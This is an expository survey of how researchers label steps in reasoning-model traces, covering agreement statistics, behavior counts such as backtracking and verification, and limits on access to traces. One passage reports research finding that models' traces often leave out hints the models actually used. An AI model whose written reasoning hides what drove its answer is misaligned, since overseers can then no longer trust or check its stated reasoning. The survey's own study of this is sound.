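# Labeling the Functional Steps in Reasoning-Model Traces

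## Reasoning traces, labels and measures of agreement

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. The text before the answer is the model's trace. Since 2025, researchers have been dividing traces into pieces and labeling each one by its function in the solution: restating the problem, planning, calculating, checking an earlier result, abandoning an approach, or giving the answer. Some took their labels from think-aloud research on students, others from textbooks on problem solving or from the traces themselves, and no set of labels has become standard.

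Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, dates the concept to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with a technical paper that gave other developers a blueprint. In *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, Anthropic describes the reasoning in terms close to the labels, saying that the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail.

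Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, give a formal definition. A model receives a prompt *x*, generates a trace *r* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ (a token is a word or part of a word), and then generates an answer *y*. The probability of the whole output is

p(r, y | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) · p(y | x, r)

Each token depends on the prompt and every token before it, and the answer depends on the prompt and the full trace. The formula doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins, so readers divide the trace into steps themselves. They can have a lot of text to divide, since OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem.

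The following trace, composed for illustration, is much shorter. The question is how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 takes up.

1. We need the number of bits in 66666 base 16.
2. Each base-16 digit is four bits.
3. So I'll multiply the number of digits by four.
4. 5 × 4 = 20.
5. Wait, the leading digit may not need all four bits.
6. 6 in binary is 110, which has three bits.
7. So the total is 3 + 16 = 19.
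8. Check: the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19.
9. The answer is 19.

The answer is correct (2^18 is 262,144 and 2^19 is 524,288). A grader who looks only at sentence 9 would see that but miss the wrong total in sentence 4. Marking a trace down for every error would penalize this one for a mistake it later corrects. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped which steps fed into which others and found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer. A trace can also end in a correct answer despite logical inconsistencies or unsupported jumps, as *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) points out.

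Single words are too small a unit for labeling functional steps. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) labels individual tokens, with categories such as symbolic math (digits, operators, equations) and meta-discourse ("first", "we need to", "let's"). Those labels suit a study of which tokens matter most. But "5 × 4 = 20" and "3 + 16 = 19" are both symbolic math, and that label doesn't show that the second total replaces the first. This is why researchers are interested in units of about a sentence. There is also a commercial reason to label steps, because each additional token costs money. *TRACES* (2026) tags steps to decide when a model can stop reasoning.

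### The parts of a scheme

An annotation scheme needs a unit to label, a set of labels with definitions, and rules for assigning them. The unit, called a segment, can be a paragraph, a sentence, a clause or, for models that operate software, a tool call. Lee and colleagues compared six schemes for describing the structure of reasoning. Four used paragraphs as segments, one used sentences, and their own used parts of sentences.

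The choice of segment affects the labels. Lee and colleagues give the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half reports a result and the second half plans a check. If each sentence gets one label, the annotator can record only one of these functions, so Lee and colleagues split such sentences in two. *STOP* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, divided the text using a rule of thumb, and most of the disagreements between its human and model labels came from that division. A segment might both explore an idea and state an intermediate conclusion. The human labeled one function and the model the other, and both choices were reasonable. A scheme can instead allow several labels per segment, but it then needs a rule for how much agreement to count when two annotators share one label out of two.

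The guidebook holds the definitions, examples and tie-breaking rules that annotators follow. The token-labeling prompt in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* is a strict example. It requires exactly one category per token, fixed priorities between categories, and the same category for all pieces of one word. The category still depends on context, since an arithmetic verb such as "add" counts as meta-discourse when it introduces a step but not when it expresses a mathematical relation.

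Labeling guidelines tend to develop from disagreements between annotators. In the work of Lee and colleagues, two people labeled each trace independently, then discussed where they differed. The team added the outcomes to the guidelines and to the examples for their model annotator, a language model prompted to assign the labels. Researchers use model annotators because hand labeling is slow. The team labeled 31 traces (about 2,100 steps) by hand and 1,260 traces (about 247,700 steps) by machine. The hand-labeled segments then served as a gold set, a collection of human labels for testing model annotators.

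### Wording and computation

A functional label describes what the wording of a segment expresses. Sentence 8 of the bit-counting trace opens with "Check:", and most readers would take it for a check. But the wording does not show whether the model's internal computation tested the result at that point, or had already fixed on 19 and produced the kind of sentence that usually follows. Jeong and colleagues present their categories as a way to analyze functions expressed in text, and disclaim any complete account of the hidden computation.

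There is evidence that traces can omit information a model used. Anthropic researchers gave models hints and checked whether their traces mentioned the hints they used. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?*, a news report on the research. Labeling cannot recover an unmentioned hint, because the trace contains no segment to label. The problem may be growing. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer systems can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail.

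Lee and colleagues had annotators judge from the text which earlier steps each step drew on. They compared those links with a causal measure of how much the model's predictions for a later step change when an earlier one is masked. The causal scores recovered the annotators' links better than chance, but not significantly better than guessing that each step depends on the few steps right before it.

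Still, the labels correlate with the model's internal activations. Jeong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to predict a segment's label. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the segment's words. So the activations carry information about the labeled function beyond the segment's vocabulary. This correlation does not show that a sentence labeled as a check did any checking.

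### Measuring agreement

If two annotators with the same guidebook label the same traces differently, the labels depend on who assigned them as much as on the text. The simplest measure of consistency between annotators is raw agreement, the share of segments to which both gave the same label. Its weakness is that it includes matches that happen by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when there are two annotators:

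κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random while keeping their overall label frequencies. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for each label and adding the products. For example, Ana and Ben label the same 100 sentences. Ana labels 60 as computing, 20 as planning and 20 as checking, while Ben's counts are 50, 30 and 20. Expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. If they agree on 80 sentences, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67, which means they achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

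Now suppose that the traces are mostly arithmetic, and that Ana and Ben each label 90 sentences computing and 10 checking. Expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Say they agree on 84 sentences, 82 that both call computing and 2 that both call checking. Raw agreement is higher than before, 84% against 80%, but kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The low kappa is appropriate because each of them labeled ten sentences checking, and only two were the same sentences. The 84% would mislead anyone who wanted to count checks in these traces.

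*STOP* reports 88.9% raw agreement between a model and human labels on 463 segments. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.82 if the agreement expected by chance was 40%, or 0.63 if one label dominated and chance agreement was 70%. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, the same annotators with the same habits can score differently on two sets of traces, so small differences in kappa between studies mean little.

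Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators per segment. Different segments can have different annotators, as long as the number per segment stays the same. Observed agreement is now the share of annotator pairs who agree on a segment, averaged over all segments. If two of three annotators choose planning and the third chooses computing, one of the three pairs agrees, so the segment scores 1/3. Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all annotations. The final formula is the same as Cohen's.

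Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels at random among the segments. Labels from unordered categories, such as planning and checking, either match or don't, but when categories are ordered, alpha can weight disagreements by how far apart the labels are. Alpha works with any number of annotators and doesn't require each of them to label everything, so it suits projects that split the work.

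Lee and colleagues used alpha for this reason, with four annotators, two on each trace. They obtained 0.885 for the labels on 1,657 steps and 0.919 for the links between steps, over 122,630 possible pairs. Most pairs have no link, so "no link" is the dominant label in the second task. In the team's machine-labeled traces, each step has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links on average. If the hand-labeled traces are similar, about 97 or 98% of the pairs are unlinked, and two people who drew links at random at that rate would agree on roughly 95% of the pairs. An alpha of 0.919 is therefore informative here, while raw agreement would not be.

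Lee and colleagues follow Krippendorff in treating values above 0.8 as highly reliable. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* calls 0.816 substantial agreement, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses the same term for 0.72. These descriptions are conventions, and whether a value is high enough depends on how the labels will be used. A scheme with a kappa of 0.7 may be adequate for estimating how much planning a thousand traces contain but useless for finding the one sentence where a particular model changed course.

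### Humans and models as annotators

Agreement between humans shows whether people can apply the definitions consistently. When it is low, there is no settled human answer for a model annotator to match. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.29 between annotators of reasoning models' traces, rising to 0.48 under a revised scheme. Who the annotators are also matters. Lee and colleagues' alpha of 0.885 came from four of the paper's authors, who knew what the categories were for. Annotators with only the guidebook could well agree less.

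Jeong and colleagues used seven annotators, three authors and four other people. Three annotators labeled each of 84 segments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.666. At least two of the three chose the same label for 81 of the segments, a count that includes two-to-one splits as well as unanimous labels.

How well a model agrees with human labelers helps indicate whether it can take over the labeling. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 of Jeong and colleagues' 84 segments (76.2%, Cohen's kappa 0.715). In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, two humans relabeled a random sample of coding traces, and their labels agreed with the machine's at a kappa of 0.816. High agreement supports using the model only if the human labels are good, and only for the kinds of traces in the sample.

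Having people correct a model's labels, rather than label from scratch, can also inflate the model's score. Lee and colleagues tested their model annotators both ways using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that the model finds. Against the gold set, which people had labeled from scratch, the models scored 0.865 on steps and 0.646 on links. When the researchers instead edited the model's output on 30 traces and compared the output with the edited version, the scores rose to 0.909 and 0.869. Part of the rise may come from the traces, which differed between the two tests. But the gap of 0.22 on links is large, and a person who corrects existing labels will probably leave many doubtful ones unchanged, so labels made without seeing the model's output are the better test.

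Agreement between models is the easiest kind to obtain and the weakest evidence that labels are correct. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, three small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba labeled every sentence independently, and each sentence received the majority label. Their kappa was 0.72. They disagreed mostly over whether admitting an error counts as correcting oneself or as changing strategy, which shows where the definitions are vague. Kappa cannot show that the labels are right, because three models that learned from similar text might all mistakenly treat every "Wait" as a correction.

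The same paper compared how often each behavior occurred per problem according to each model, and the average rank correlation was 0.85. These rates can correlate even where the sentence labels differ, because the extra sentences an annotator labels as checks in one place can offset the checks it misses in another.

### What it means for a scheme to transfer

Most schemes are developed from a narrow set of traces, typically from a few models solving mathematics problems. Transfer to other models or subjects can mean three different things, and a scheme can transfer in one sense but not in another.

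Transfer can mean that annotators still agree on the new material, so agreement has to be measured again. Lee and colleagues measured alpha on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions answered by one model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then labeled traces from five models, including traces that argue for or against debating motions such as a ban on flag burning. Their alpha does not measure how well people would agree on those traces.

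It can also mean that the labels turn up in similar proportions and in a similar order. The same study counted how often each combination of step, link and next step occurred, and compared models by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, differed by 0.083, while the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010. The traces grouped mainly by subject (mathematics, science or argument) rather than by model. Different proportions in a new subject need not count against a scheme, since debating, for example, may call for less calculation.

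Finally, transfer can mean that a classifier trained on one model or subject works on another without retraining. This is easy to confuse with repeating the experiment on another model. Jeong and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and got a score of 0.958 on Llama-3-8B, which is good evidence that their method works on another model. Testing transfer would mean using a probe fitted to Qwen on Llama without changing it, which is harder.

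### Which traces researchers can read

All of this requires the trace, which researchers mostly do not have for the leading commercial models. Anthropic offers no setting that returns Claude's raw reasoning. It returns at most a summary written by a different model, and on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records, but Anthropic changed to summaries with Claude 4. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens of its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, whose list of models includes one from the Gemini 4 generation, describes an encrypted record of the reasoning plus an optional summary. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes much the same arrangement for Grok 4.7.

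One motive is competition and the risk of copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that traces are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The company also argues that a copy could acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Several Chinese developers do provide the reasoning text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the V4 models' chain of thought in a separate field, and Kimi's *use thinking models* describes a similar field for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models produce a raw chain of thought that anyone running them can read, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this.

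A summary of a trace is a poor substitute for the trace itself when labeling, because the summarizer chooses the wording and what to leave out. A summary of the bit-counting trace might read "Four bits per digit, less one for the leading 6, gives 19." This is accurate but omits the wrong total, the "Wait" and the check. Counts of checks or abandoned approaches in such text would reflect the summarizer more than the model. For this reason, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from its comparison and studies twelve open models instead. Lee and colleagues also used open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and gpt-oss), and they acknowledge that closed models might behave differently.

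## Four problem-solving behaviors counted in training studies

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Some models improve greatly under this training, while others soon stop improving. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why by counting four behaviors in the models' text: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. They found that the model that improved more had shown more of these behaviors before training.

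Other researchers have reused the four labels, and some use them as a baseline for categories that a language model proposes. Most changed the annotator, the unit of text or the definitions, so "verification" in one study can cover text that another study labels differently.

### Definitions and counting

Gandhi and colleagues worked mainly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle requires search but little mathematical knowledge, which makes it easier to separate a model's problem-solving behavior from its knowledge.

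The definitions below are theirs, and the examples are made up for this puzzle:

- Verification is the systematic checking of intermediate results: "30 + 4 is 34, which is not 32."
- Backtracking is the explicit revision of an approach after an error: "Adding overshoots, so I'll try subtracting 25 instead."
- Subgoal setting breaks the problem into manageable steps: "First I'll try to make 8."
- Backward chaining starts from the desired outcome: "32 is 8 × 4, so three of the numbers have to give 8."

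Subgoal setting and backward chaining are hard to tell apart. For example, "32 is 8 × 4, so I first need to make 8" works backward from the target and also states an intermediate goal.

Gandhi and colleagues chose these four behaviors for two reasons. Language models at the time mostly reasoned linearly, with each step building on the one before, whereas the four behaviors depart from this pattern in ways that resemble a search. The behaviors are also easy to identify in text and match how people solve such puzzles or construct proofs. The researchers do not consider the list complete and mention drawing analogies and recognizing what one already knows as other candidates. The scheme also has no labels for restating the problem, calculating or giving the answer, so it leaves much of a trace unlabeled.

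The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the behaviors in each trace. They asked it four separate questions, one per behavior, each with examples, to get the number of distinct occurrences. They then averaged the counts over many traces.

This method does not divide traces into segments. It leaves GPT-4o-mini to determine what counts as one occurrence, and the model's output does not show where the occurrences are. Because the four questions are independent, one sentence can count toward two behaviors. Gandhi and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to balance cost and capability, and they do not report comparing its counts with human labels, even in the appendix on their measurements.

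### The Countdown experiments

The team trained two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, correct formatting earned 0.1, and nothing rewarded the four behaviors directly. Both models started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. When training ended at step 250, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

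Verification and backtracking became more frequent as Qwen improved, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviors throughout. Before training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, the latter more than twenty times Qwen's size. Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

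But two models can differ in many ways, so the team also changed the behaviors directly. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained the models on example solutions, a step they call priming. For each of five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles, and the team used 1,000 of those solutions for training. One dataset combined all four behaviors, one had backtracking alone, and three paired backtracking with one other behavior. The team told Claude to use only the specified behaviors.

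Both models improved substantially with reinforcement learning after being primed with backtracking, and Llama now matched Qwen's improvement. In the models primed with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming data paired them only with backtracking.

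Longer output might have explained the gains, so the team prepared two control datasets. One contained empty traces, and the other contained traces filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of those in the four-behavior dataset. After priming on either one, Llama reached only about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without priming. Priming on empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors.

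Llama primed only on wrong solutions that contained the four behaviors did as well as Llama primed on correct ones, so the improvement did not depend on seeing correct answers. This does not mean that any text in the right style would have worked, because the wrong solutions were still attempts at Countdown, with arithmetic aimed at a target.

A final experiment drew on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, rather than Countdown. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B search the collection for the four behaviors and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. They then had the same model rewrite documents as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviors and one with few of them. After further training on the rich set, Llama again matched Qwen under reinforcement learning, but it improved little after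 training on the other set.

These experiments are good evidence that the behaviors affect learning. Most of it does not depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, because the priming datasets differed in the instructions Claude received and the outcome was the share of puzzles solved. The counts matter more for the claim that some behaviors grew during training while others faded. All five behavior datasets included backtracking, so the experiments cannot show whether verification or subgoal setting would help without it. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviors to vary by task, and leave coding, games and creative writing to future work.

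### Checking without saying so

Late in training, the labels fit Qwen's text poorly. The model had earlier stated its checks in words, for example by noting that a product was too high, but now it tried one combination after another, without comment, until it found the right one.

A made-up trace for the puzzle above shows the difficulty:

30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43  
(30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23  
(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

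No line in the trace compares a result with the target. An annotator looking for phrases like "which is not equal to 32" would count no verifications, and probably no backtracks, since no line explicitly rejects an earlier one. But the trace stops when it reaches 32, so something in the model's computation presumably distinguished 32 from 43 and 23. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as implicit checking.

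A falling verification count can therefore mean that a model checks less or that it checks just as often in fewer words. The count alone can't distinguish the two, but accuracy can help, since a model that stopped checking should start to submit wrong totals. The opposite error can occur with "Check:", which a model can write without checking anything.

### How well people agree with the counts

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, reused the prompt and its examples with a stronger annotator, Gemini-2.5-Pro. They write that multiple human raters had verified the prompt, although Gandhi and colleagues report no such result. More usefully, they ran their own comparison on 80 traces, 30 from general reasoning problems and 50 from Qwen-2.5-3B during reinforcement learning.

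Cohen's kappa suits labels on segments, and here each annotator produces a number per trace. Kim and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation, which for two annotators with counts *x* and *y* equals

ICC = 2 · cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y))

The numerator measures how much the two annotators' counts rise and fall together, and the denominator measures how much each annotator's counts vary between traces. A value of 1 means that the counts move together perfectly, even if they aren't equal. For example, if one annotator finds 1, 2 and 3 checks in three traces and another finds 4, 5 and 6, the ICC is 1. The ICC shows whether annotators agree on which traces contain more checks, and is unaffected if one of them overcounts by a constant amount.

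| Behavior | Gemini-2.5-Pro and a human | Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Backtracking | 0.921 | 0.829 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.559 | 0.810 |
| Backward chaining | 0.578 | 0.756 |

Agreement with the human rater averaged 0.76, which the paper calls substantial. But Gemini and the human agreed closely on verification and backtracking and much less on working backward and announcing a goal, perhaps partly because those two overlap. For these behaviors, the models also agreed with each other much more than Gemini agreed with the human, so agreement between models alone would have made the labels look better than they are. The high value for verification may be partly due to the Countdown traces, where checks tend to follow a formula. Because the annotator was Gemini-2.5-Pro, these results don't validate the original counts by GPT-4o-mini.

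Kim and colleagues used the counts to study a different idea, that reasoning models do better because their traces resemble a conversation between several people. In a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they amplified an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The average trace also gained 5.8 verifications and 0.6 to 0.9 instances of each of the other three behaviors. In their statistical model, the effect on accuracy had a coefficient of 0.066 through the four behaviors and 0.228 directly, so the behaviors accounted for only about a fifth of the total effect.

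Their main labels describe conversation instead. One of them, conflict of perspectives, covers expressions such as "Wait, that can't be right", which an annotator using the four behaviors as labels would probably count as verification or backtracking. The same words can therefore be used to describe reasoning as search or as debate, depending on which labels the annotator has.

### From counts to labeled steps

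In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to counting behaviors over a whole trace. The annotator may count repeated steps several times, and it may force text into one of the four behaviors when none fits. They were studying how the language of a trace affects reasoning, and they controlled the language by supplying the trace's opening words, such as "Okay" for English.

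Their method divides the trace into steps, then labels each one. GPT-4o marked the step boundaries in example traces, and the team trained a small model on these to find boundaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash then gave every step one of the four labels or "Others", which covers continuations of the previous step and anything that fits no other label. The team had tried more detailed schemes, with labels such as problem reading, but found them too complex for the model annotators. The boundary model reproduced GPT-4o's boundaries with an F1 of about 95%, but this score doesn't measure whether the behavior labels are right.

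Tam and colleagues compared the two methods on traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model solving mathematics problems. These are the average numbers per English trace:

| Behavior | Counted over the whole trace | Labeled step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 6.02 | 2.73 |
| Backtracking | 4.66 | 0.76 |
| Verification | 6.90 | 7.27 |
| Backward chaining | 2.45 | 0.016 |

Backtracking fell to a sixth of its earlier level, and backward chaining almost vanished. The paper describes the new numbers as always lower, but verification was slightly higher in English, Chinese and Korean, so overcounting cannot be the whole explanation. Each step gets only one label, so a step that rejects an approach and then plans another can count only once. Some text labeled "Others" might also have been included under the counting method.

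The definition of backward chaining also changed. In Gandhi and colleagues' version, the model starts from the goal and reasons back to what would produce it. Tam and colleagues' prompt describes a model that works backward from its answer to test whether it can derive the variables in the problem. This is closer to checking an answer, and some steps that count as backward chaining under the original definition may have received a different label.

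This makes one of their findings about language doubtful. They report that Chinese promotes subgoal setting (a correlation of 0.50) and English encourages backward chaining (0.30), and they suggest that each language activates problem-solving habits from its culture. But their English traces averaged only 0.016 instances of backward chaining, or about one per 60 traces, at least for the model whose counts they give. A correlation based on so few cases could easily come from a handful of labels. They also describe correlating the counts with accuracy, which doesn't test whether a language makes a behavior more common. They acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

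Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) extended the labeling to the entire trace in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They had trained a 15-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly and wanted to know what had disappeared from its traces. GPT-5.4 divided each trace into steps that together had to reproduce the text exactly, then assigned each step one of eight labels. Four labels were the familiar behaviors, and the other four were problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive steps (those that repeat an established result or add only filler).

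Their prompt also has exclusion rules for the pairs of labels whose original definitions are close. Verification ends when the model has found out whether a result holds, and any change of course after that is backtracking. A step counts as subgoal setting only if the model announces the target before working on it. Simplifying an expression is forward reasoning, while concluding from the goal what a variable must satisfy is backward chaining.

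A more questionable rule required GPT-5.4 to relabel a step as non-productive if its conclusion had already appeared, even if the step looked like verification. Suppose a model gets 19 by one method and confirms it by another. A mathematician would call the second calculation a check, but the rule makes it non-productive.

On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the share of non-productive steps fell from 21.4% before training to 14.2% after. The combined share of the four behaviors rose from about 11% to 17%. Verification rose the most (5.3% to 8.1%) and backtracking rose slightly (5.6% to 6.4%), while subgoal setting and backward chaining stayed rare, at 1.4% and 1.0% after training. The number of steps per trace stayed about the same, but on correct answers each step used about 35% fewer tokens. Pardinas and colleagues conclude that the model learned to express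 its reasoning more concisely without making it shallower.

The token counts support this fairly well. The shift in labels is weaker evidence, because the paper reports no human validation of the labels and the competition has only 30 problems. The repetition rule also makes the labels depend on one another. If the trained model repeats itself less, fewer of its checks lose the verification label, so measured verification could rise even if the model checks its work no more than before.

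### When branching becomes excessive

Gandhi and colleagues found that models with too few of these behaviors learned poorly. Li, Xi and colleagues found a case where a related behavior was too common (*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, 2026). They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce another model's traces. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers. They trained four student models on each set. Every student's average accuracy across five benchmarks was higher after training on the gpt-oss traces than on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, by 4.8 to 21 percentage points.

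To find out why, the team had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each step as Propose, Deduce, Verify or Backtrack. This scheme drops subgoal setting and backward chaining. Deduce covers steps that advance the current line of reasoning, and Propose covers steps that branch to an alternative. Propose made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's, while Deduce made up 62.0% and 74.6%, respectively. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, 53% of Propose steps were followed by another Propose step, compared with 34% in gpt-oss's. Student models trained on DeepSeek-R1 learned the same pattern of moving from idea to idea without working any of them out.

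These figures leave only 4.7% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 2.9% of gpt-oss's for Verify and Backtrack combined. However, moving to an alternative now counts as Propose, which probably includes many steps that Gandhi and colleagues would have counted as backtracking, so the low share does not show that DeepSeek-R1 rarely abandons an approach.

Two interventions support the interpretation that many of the branches were redundant. In one of them, the researchers deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace and retrained the students. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces lost little accuracy and improved on some benchmarks. Those trained on gpt-oss traces lost more, as one would expect if the steps in those traces depend closely on each other.

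The team also removed the traces that branched most. The traces average more than 200 steps, so labeling every step would have cost too much. Instead, the team ranked traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% after training on all of DeepSeek-R1's traces, 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest branching words, and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead gave 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from shorter traces. This is the most practical result in the study, but it is direct evidence only for counting keywords and indirect evidence for the labels from DeepSeek-V3.2.

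The two studies are compatible. Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever backtracked, so examples of backtracking gave reinforcement learning a behavior to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1's traces already contain so many changes of direction that a student model trained on them can learn to change direction without good reason. Neither result shows that a higher count of these behaviors generally means better reasoning.

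### Three ways to detect backtracking

Counting keywords takes little effort, and "wait" is the obvious keyword for backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) needed a quick measure while steering a model toward backtracking. They tested the keyword on traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model answering 300 questions, comparing it with labels that GPT-4o assigned to each sentence.

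GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 65% of the sentences it labeled as backtracking contained "wait". Treating its labels as correct gives the keyword an F1 score of 64%. Raw agreement would be much higher because GPT-4o labeled fewer than 2% of all sentences as backtracking. If the share were exactly 2%, keyword matching would give the same result as GPT-4o on about 98.5% of sentences, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.63.

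The researchers then read the sentences that the keyword "wait" had found and themselves judged about 83% of them to be backtracking. Some of the keyword's apparent errors were therefore mistakes by GPT-4o, which had given backtracking sentences other labels, such as estimating uncertainty. The 83% figure doesn't measure how much backtracking happens without a "wait". One of the paper's sample traces, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, turns to a new approach with "Alternatively", which a search for "wait" would miss.

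The keyword also became less reliable when the researchers steered the model. At the strongest setting in the comparison, GPT-4o labeled only 48% of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking, and F1 fell to 54%. An intervention can make a model write "wait" more often without a matching increase in backtracking, so a keyword count can overstate the intervention's effect. Ward and colleagues consider both the keyword and GPT-4o adequate for their own purposes, but recommend better measures where precision matters.

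*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score. The researchers generated 6,000 traces with Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems, and treated every non-empty line as a segment. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, then labeled each line as continue, stall, backtrack or exit and gave a confidence for each option. The researchers used the confidence in "backtrack" as a measure of severity. They counted a line as an event if this confidence reached a chosen threshold, even if another label scored higher.

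Their definition of backtracking is broad, covering revisiting an assumption and redoing a derivation as well as abandoning an approach. In their example, a line introducing a check scores 15 and a line beginning "Wait, wait" scores 70. Confidence is a doubtful measure of severity, since an annotator can be completely certain that a line is a correction even when the correction is trivial.

With thresholds from 20 to 40, at least 93% of the traces with correct answers contained backtracking, as did nearly all those with wrong answers. The presence of backtracking therefore does little to predict whether a trace will succeed, but its timing was more informative. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. A line in the last twentieth of a trace had a 4 to 5% chance of being a backtrack in correct traces and a 21 to 25% chance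 in wrong ones. The greater length of wrong traces does not explain this difference, because the comparison uses relative position.

Wrong traces also had more bursts, which are groups of two or more events with gaps of at most 500 words. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces averaged about 4.7 bursts, against 1.8 or 1.9 for correct ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi interpret this as a difference between useful repair and unstable reasoning. But they segment traces by line, and in their own example, four consecutive lines about a single doubt count as four events and form a burst. A paragraph-based scheme might record one backtrack there. Some bursts may therefore be one long reconsideration rather than repeated failure, though a long reconsideration could still be a bad sign.

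A stopping rule based on bursts did better than a fixed length limit when applied 2,000 to 8,000 words into a trace, but simple length limits were competitive on finished traces. Discarding traces longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 80.6%, but removed 30% of the traces.

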